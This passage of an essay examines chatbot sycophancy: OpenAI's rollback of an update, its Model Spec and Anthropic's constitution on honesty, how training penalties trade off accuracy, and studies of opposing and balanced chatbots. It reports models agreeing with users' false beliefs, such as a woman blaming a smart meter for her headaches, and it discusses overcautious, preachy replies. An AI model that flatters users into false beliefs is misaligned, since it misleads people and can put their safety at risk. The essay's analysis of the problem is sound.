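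OpenAI restored an earlier version, which changed what ChatGPT would tell hundreds of millions of people the following week. In its first statement, the company said it also planned to revise its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

The company did not correct the replies people had already received. A carmaker that recalls a car for faulty brakes repairs the cars already on the road, but someone whom the April model had encouraged to act on a false suspicion still had the suspicion. If a chatbot has a speaker's duties, that person was owed a retraction, perhaps a message at the next login saying that an earlier answer had been wrong. To send it, the company would have had to search private conversations for bad advice, which many users would not have wanted.

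### Where the demands conflict

All three replies deny that the meter is to blame and mention carbon monoxide, so a company could satisfy much of each view. It would still have to make some choices where the views disagree.

| Design choice | If the chatbot has a speaker's duties | If it is an instrument | If the company answers in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think" | Keep it, because it marks a commitment | Drop it, because nobody is thinking | Keep it if it helps people judge the answer |
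| A user's false premise | Object to it | Give everyone the same evidence | Object if harm is foreseeable |
| Records of past conversations | Keep them, so that the chatbot can correct its mistakes | Avoid them, because an old guess could affect a new answer | Keep what is needed to detect harm |
| After a faulty update | Correct the people it misled | Publish the defect | Withdraw it and improve the tests |

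The hardest choice is whether the model should use first-person language. On the instrument view, "I" is a small deception, but in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, a phrase such as "I am not sure" helped people recognise doubtful answers. A percentage might do the same without implying that somebody is unsure.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Developers now publish rules for how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool", but many of the document's rules would suit a human adviser. They forbid white lies and "lying by omission", meaning deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. Under these rules, the assistant should also be willing to disagree with users and challenge their thinking.

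OpenAI's main rule on sycophancy is that the facts in a reply should not depend on how the user phrases an objective question. The assistant may sympathise with a user's view but should not adopt it merely to agree. In one example, a user shows the assistant a definition of the American electoral college and says it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects both a reply that calls the definition great and one that says the user's point "makes sense", the phrase the woman's chatbot used.

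These rules differ from a speaker's duties in who can waive them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, either from the user or from a developer who builds a product on the model. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. If the assistant owed its honesty to the user, the developer could not waive it, just as Bob cannot release Carol from a promise she made to Alice. Even on the instrument view, the user could object to a hidden setting, as a shopper could object to rigged scales. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions.

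The Model Spec also discourages treating the assistant as its developer's spokesperson. If a user presses the assistant to take a side, it should point out that its answer does not necessarily reflect the developer's view.

Anthropic's rules come closer to treating the chatbot as a speaker. In *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026), Askell and Carlsmith write that the model should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. They distinguish this from performative assertion, which both sides know does not express the speaker's own view, as when a user asks for a persuasive essay. Butlin and Viebahn would deny that the model can make either kind of assertion. But Askell and Carlsmith say they use human terms partly because they expect the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts. The vocabulary could therefore be useful in training even if the model cannot assert anything.

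Askell and Carlsmith give the model a strong duty not to deceive and only a weak duty to volunteer information. Either duty could apply when the woman asks for help with a letter requesting removal of the meter that is "giving me headaches". If drafting the letter without comment only leaves information out, the weak duty applies, and other considerations can outweigh it. But Askell and Carlsmith count misleading implications and selective emphasis as deception. If Goldberg is right that people may take a missing objection as acceptance, drafting the letter without comment implies that her diagnosis is sound, and the strong duty applies.

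The two companies also treat expert opinion differently. For factual questions, OpenAI wants the assistant to use reliable sources and emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. Askell and Carlsmith want an assistant's confidence to follow the evidence even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Both rules lead to the same answer on smart meters, but a good library follows the first, while the second requires something more like an adviser's own judgement.

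Publishing these texts supports the view that the companies are responsible, whatever the assumptions about speech in them. Each company has publicly described the behaviour it is trying to produce, so it can hardly call the opposite behaviour unforeseeable. Both concede that their models do not always behave as described. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so users can't be sure which rules its current model already follows.

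### Training against sycophancy

A company could try to reduce sycophancy by penalising agreement during training, but the chatbot might then contradict more users who are right. Suppose a chatbot either agrees with users or contradicts them, and agrees with 90 per cent of those who are right about the cause of a symptom and 70 per cent of those who are wrong. The company subtracts a penalty p from the reward for every agreeing reply. Under the formula from Shapira and colleagues, with β = 1, this multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(−p). A penalty of about 0.85 cuts agreement with users who are wrong from 70 to 50 per cent, but it also cuts agreement with users who are right from 90 to 79 per cent, so the chatbot contradicts about twice as many of them as before.

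A "yes" from the penalised chatbot is hardly more informative than one from the original. If someone thought her suspicion had a 10 per cent chance of being right, a yes from the original chatbot should have raised her estimate to 12.5 per cent, and a yes from the penalised one should raise it to 15 per cent. If the company could instead penalise only mistaken agreement, so that the chatbot agreed with just 10 per cent of mistaken users, a yes should raise her estimate to 50 per cent. This would require the people or programs that rate replies to know which users are mistaken. They can know this about smart meters, but hardly about a quarrel when they have heard only one side.

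Evidence about current models is mixed. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec and reports broad improvement over time, though it notes that judging older models by newer rules slightly affects the comparison. The public test collection is small for the range of rules it covers, and OpenAI calls the result a "low-resolution" view. But Conlon and Schwardmann found no similar trend in sycophancy, so models may have become better at following most rules without becoming less likely to side with the user.

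### Telling people that it is an AI

Legislators have found disclosure the easiest remedy to require. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could otherwise think it was human. Operators who know that a user is a minor must repeat the reminder at least every three hours and suggest a break. The law also requires a protocol for conversations about suicide. The European Union's AI Act contains a more general duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

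Such a notice may protect someone who would otherwise fall in love with a chatbot they believed was a person. It does little for the woman, who knew from the start that she was using a program. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an AI label also did little to reduce the effect of approval. A warning about sycophancy would be more useful to her, although such warnings did not prevent every spiral in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

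### Chatbots that oppose or balance

Another remedy is to have the chatbot argue back. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* with 83 students, who discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each student talked for five to ten rounds with a GPT-3.5 bot that always disagreed with them, always agreed, or offered an argument on each side. The researchers counted an opinion as changed if the student moved between agreeing, disagreeing and having no clear view.

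| Chatbot | Students | Changed their opinion | Agreeable remarks in a later discussion with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 27 | 59% | 31% |
| Balanced | 29 | 31% | 39% |
| Agreeing | 27 | 33% | 49% |

Only the difference in opinion change between the opposing and balanced bots was statistically significant. The gap between the opposing and agreeing bots was almost as large but narrowly missed significance, which is unsurprising with 27 students in each group. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the agreeing bot made anyone's opinion firmer than it would otherwise have been.

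Students trusted the opposing bot significantly less than the others. They often praised its reasoning, whereas they described the agreeing bot as friendly and kind. Afterwards, each student discussed the same topic with a research assistant who disagreed with them at first and gradually worked towards consensus. Those who had talked to the agreeing bot were the most agreeable towards the research assistant.

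A change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement, and Song and colleagues deliberately chose a question without a settled answer. A bot that always disagrees is as insensitive to the truth as one that always agrees. It would have helped the woman with her meter, but it would also have told a woman who rightly believed her boiler was leaking that it was fine.

A balanced chatbot avoids taking sides. Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, tested one called Infobot. It showed eight climate change headlines in random order, four from a mainstream perspective and four from an alternative one, and summarised the articles the user chose. Of the 177 Americans in the first study, 84 believed strongly in conspiracy theories in general and 93 hardly at all. The second study compared 23 people who believed in conspiracy theories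 about climate change with 35 who were less inclined to believe in them.

In both studies, people liked Infobot whether or not they believed in conspiracy theories. Believers responded more positively than the others, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. People who trusted Infobot and found it useful were also more willing to use it again. These results may be too favourable, since the first study excluded anyone who had read fewer than four articles or spent less than 20 seconds with the bot, and some of those people may have disliked it.

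Dubey and colleagues measured attitudes to the chatbot, not changes in belief. Believers may have liked it because half of its headlines agreed with them. Two of the four alternative articles alleged a secret plot. Showing equal numbers of headlines for and against smart meters would likewise make a baseless worry look like one side of an even debate. Balance is better suited to questions of value, or to disputes where the evidence is divided.

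### Questions that make people reflect

A chatbot can also ask questions instead of arguing, though the motivational interviews that Argyle and colleagues tested suggest that this may change minds only modestly. Tone also matters. In a study of debating chatbots by Tanprasert and colleagues, cited by Song and colleagues, a persuasive style encouraged people to reflect more deeply, while a quarrelsome one led them to reinforce their own counterarguments.

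The chatbot's questions probably matter too. Asking "Why do you think it's the meter?" invites the woman to repeat her argument from timing, while asking "Were there days when you were away from home, and did you have headaches then?" seeks evidence that could count against the meter or point to another danger in the house.

### The costs of correcting people

A chatbot that corrects people can become tiresome or disrespectful. Askell and Carlsmith want to avoid failings such as unnecessary warnings, unrequested moral lectures, and excessive caution that leads to poor answers to medical questions. They suggest imagining two newspaper reporters, one writing about harm done by AI and the other about preachy AI. The first would be interested in a chatbot that replies "Yes, your suspicion makes sense," and the second in one that answers a question about a headache with five paragraphs on the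 psychology of false beliefs.

This complaint applies especially to the standard advice a cautious company would favour. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. The advice to see a doctor suits the woman because her headaches are new and persistent, but it would be silly for someone with one headache after a late night.

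Separating facts from decisions also helps. The chatbot should not tell her that the meter is harming her. She may still want it removed because she dislikes it, and that is for her and the electricity company to settle. In the Model Spec, OpenAI similarly rejects a reply that tells a user to leave their partner, and prefers one that helps the user think about what has changed.

Wrongly correcting users is more serious when a model has many of them. Patients whose doctor is too quick to dismiss their theories can ask another doctor, but a company that trains its model to dismiss such theories affects everyone who uses it. Suppose that, after many complaints about smart meters, the company teaches the model that household devices do not cause headaches. The model might then reassure people whose boilers are leaking carbon monoxide. The company needs to test the model on cases where a suspicious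 user is right as thoroughly as on cases where the user is wrong.

Both developers acknowledge the danger of imposing one judgement on many people. Askell and Carlsmith want the model to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people at once. OpenAI does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". These are good reasons for restraint about euthanasia or taxes, but weaker ones for restraint about whether a meter causes headaches, where a company that avoids answering leaves her with the leaflet's answer.

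Letting users choose reduces the problem for tone and style, but not for facts. OpenAI's rules allow the woman to tell the chatbot to agree with whatever she says. If honesty is a duty owed to her, she can perhaps waive it, as people do when they ask a friend for encouragement before an exam. But she cannot waive it for her husband, who may read the reply without knowing what she asked for. If the company is responsible for foreseeable harm, it still has a reason to make the chatbot mention carbon monoxide.
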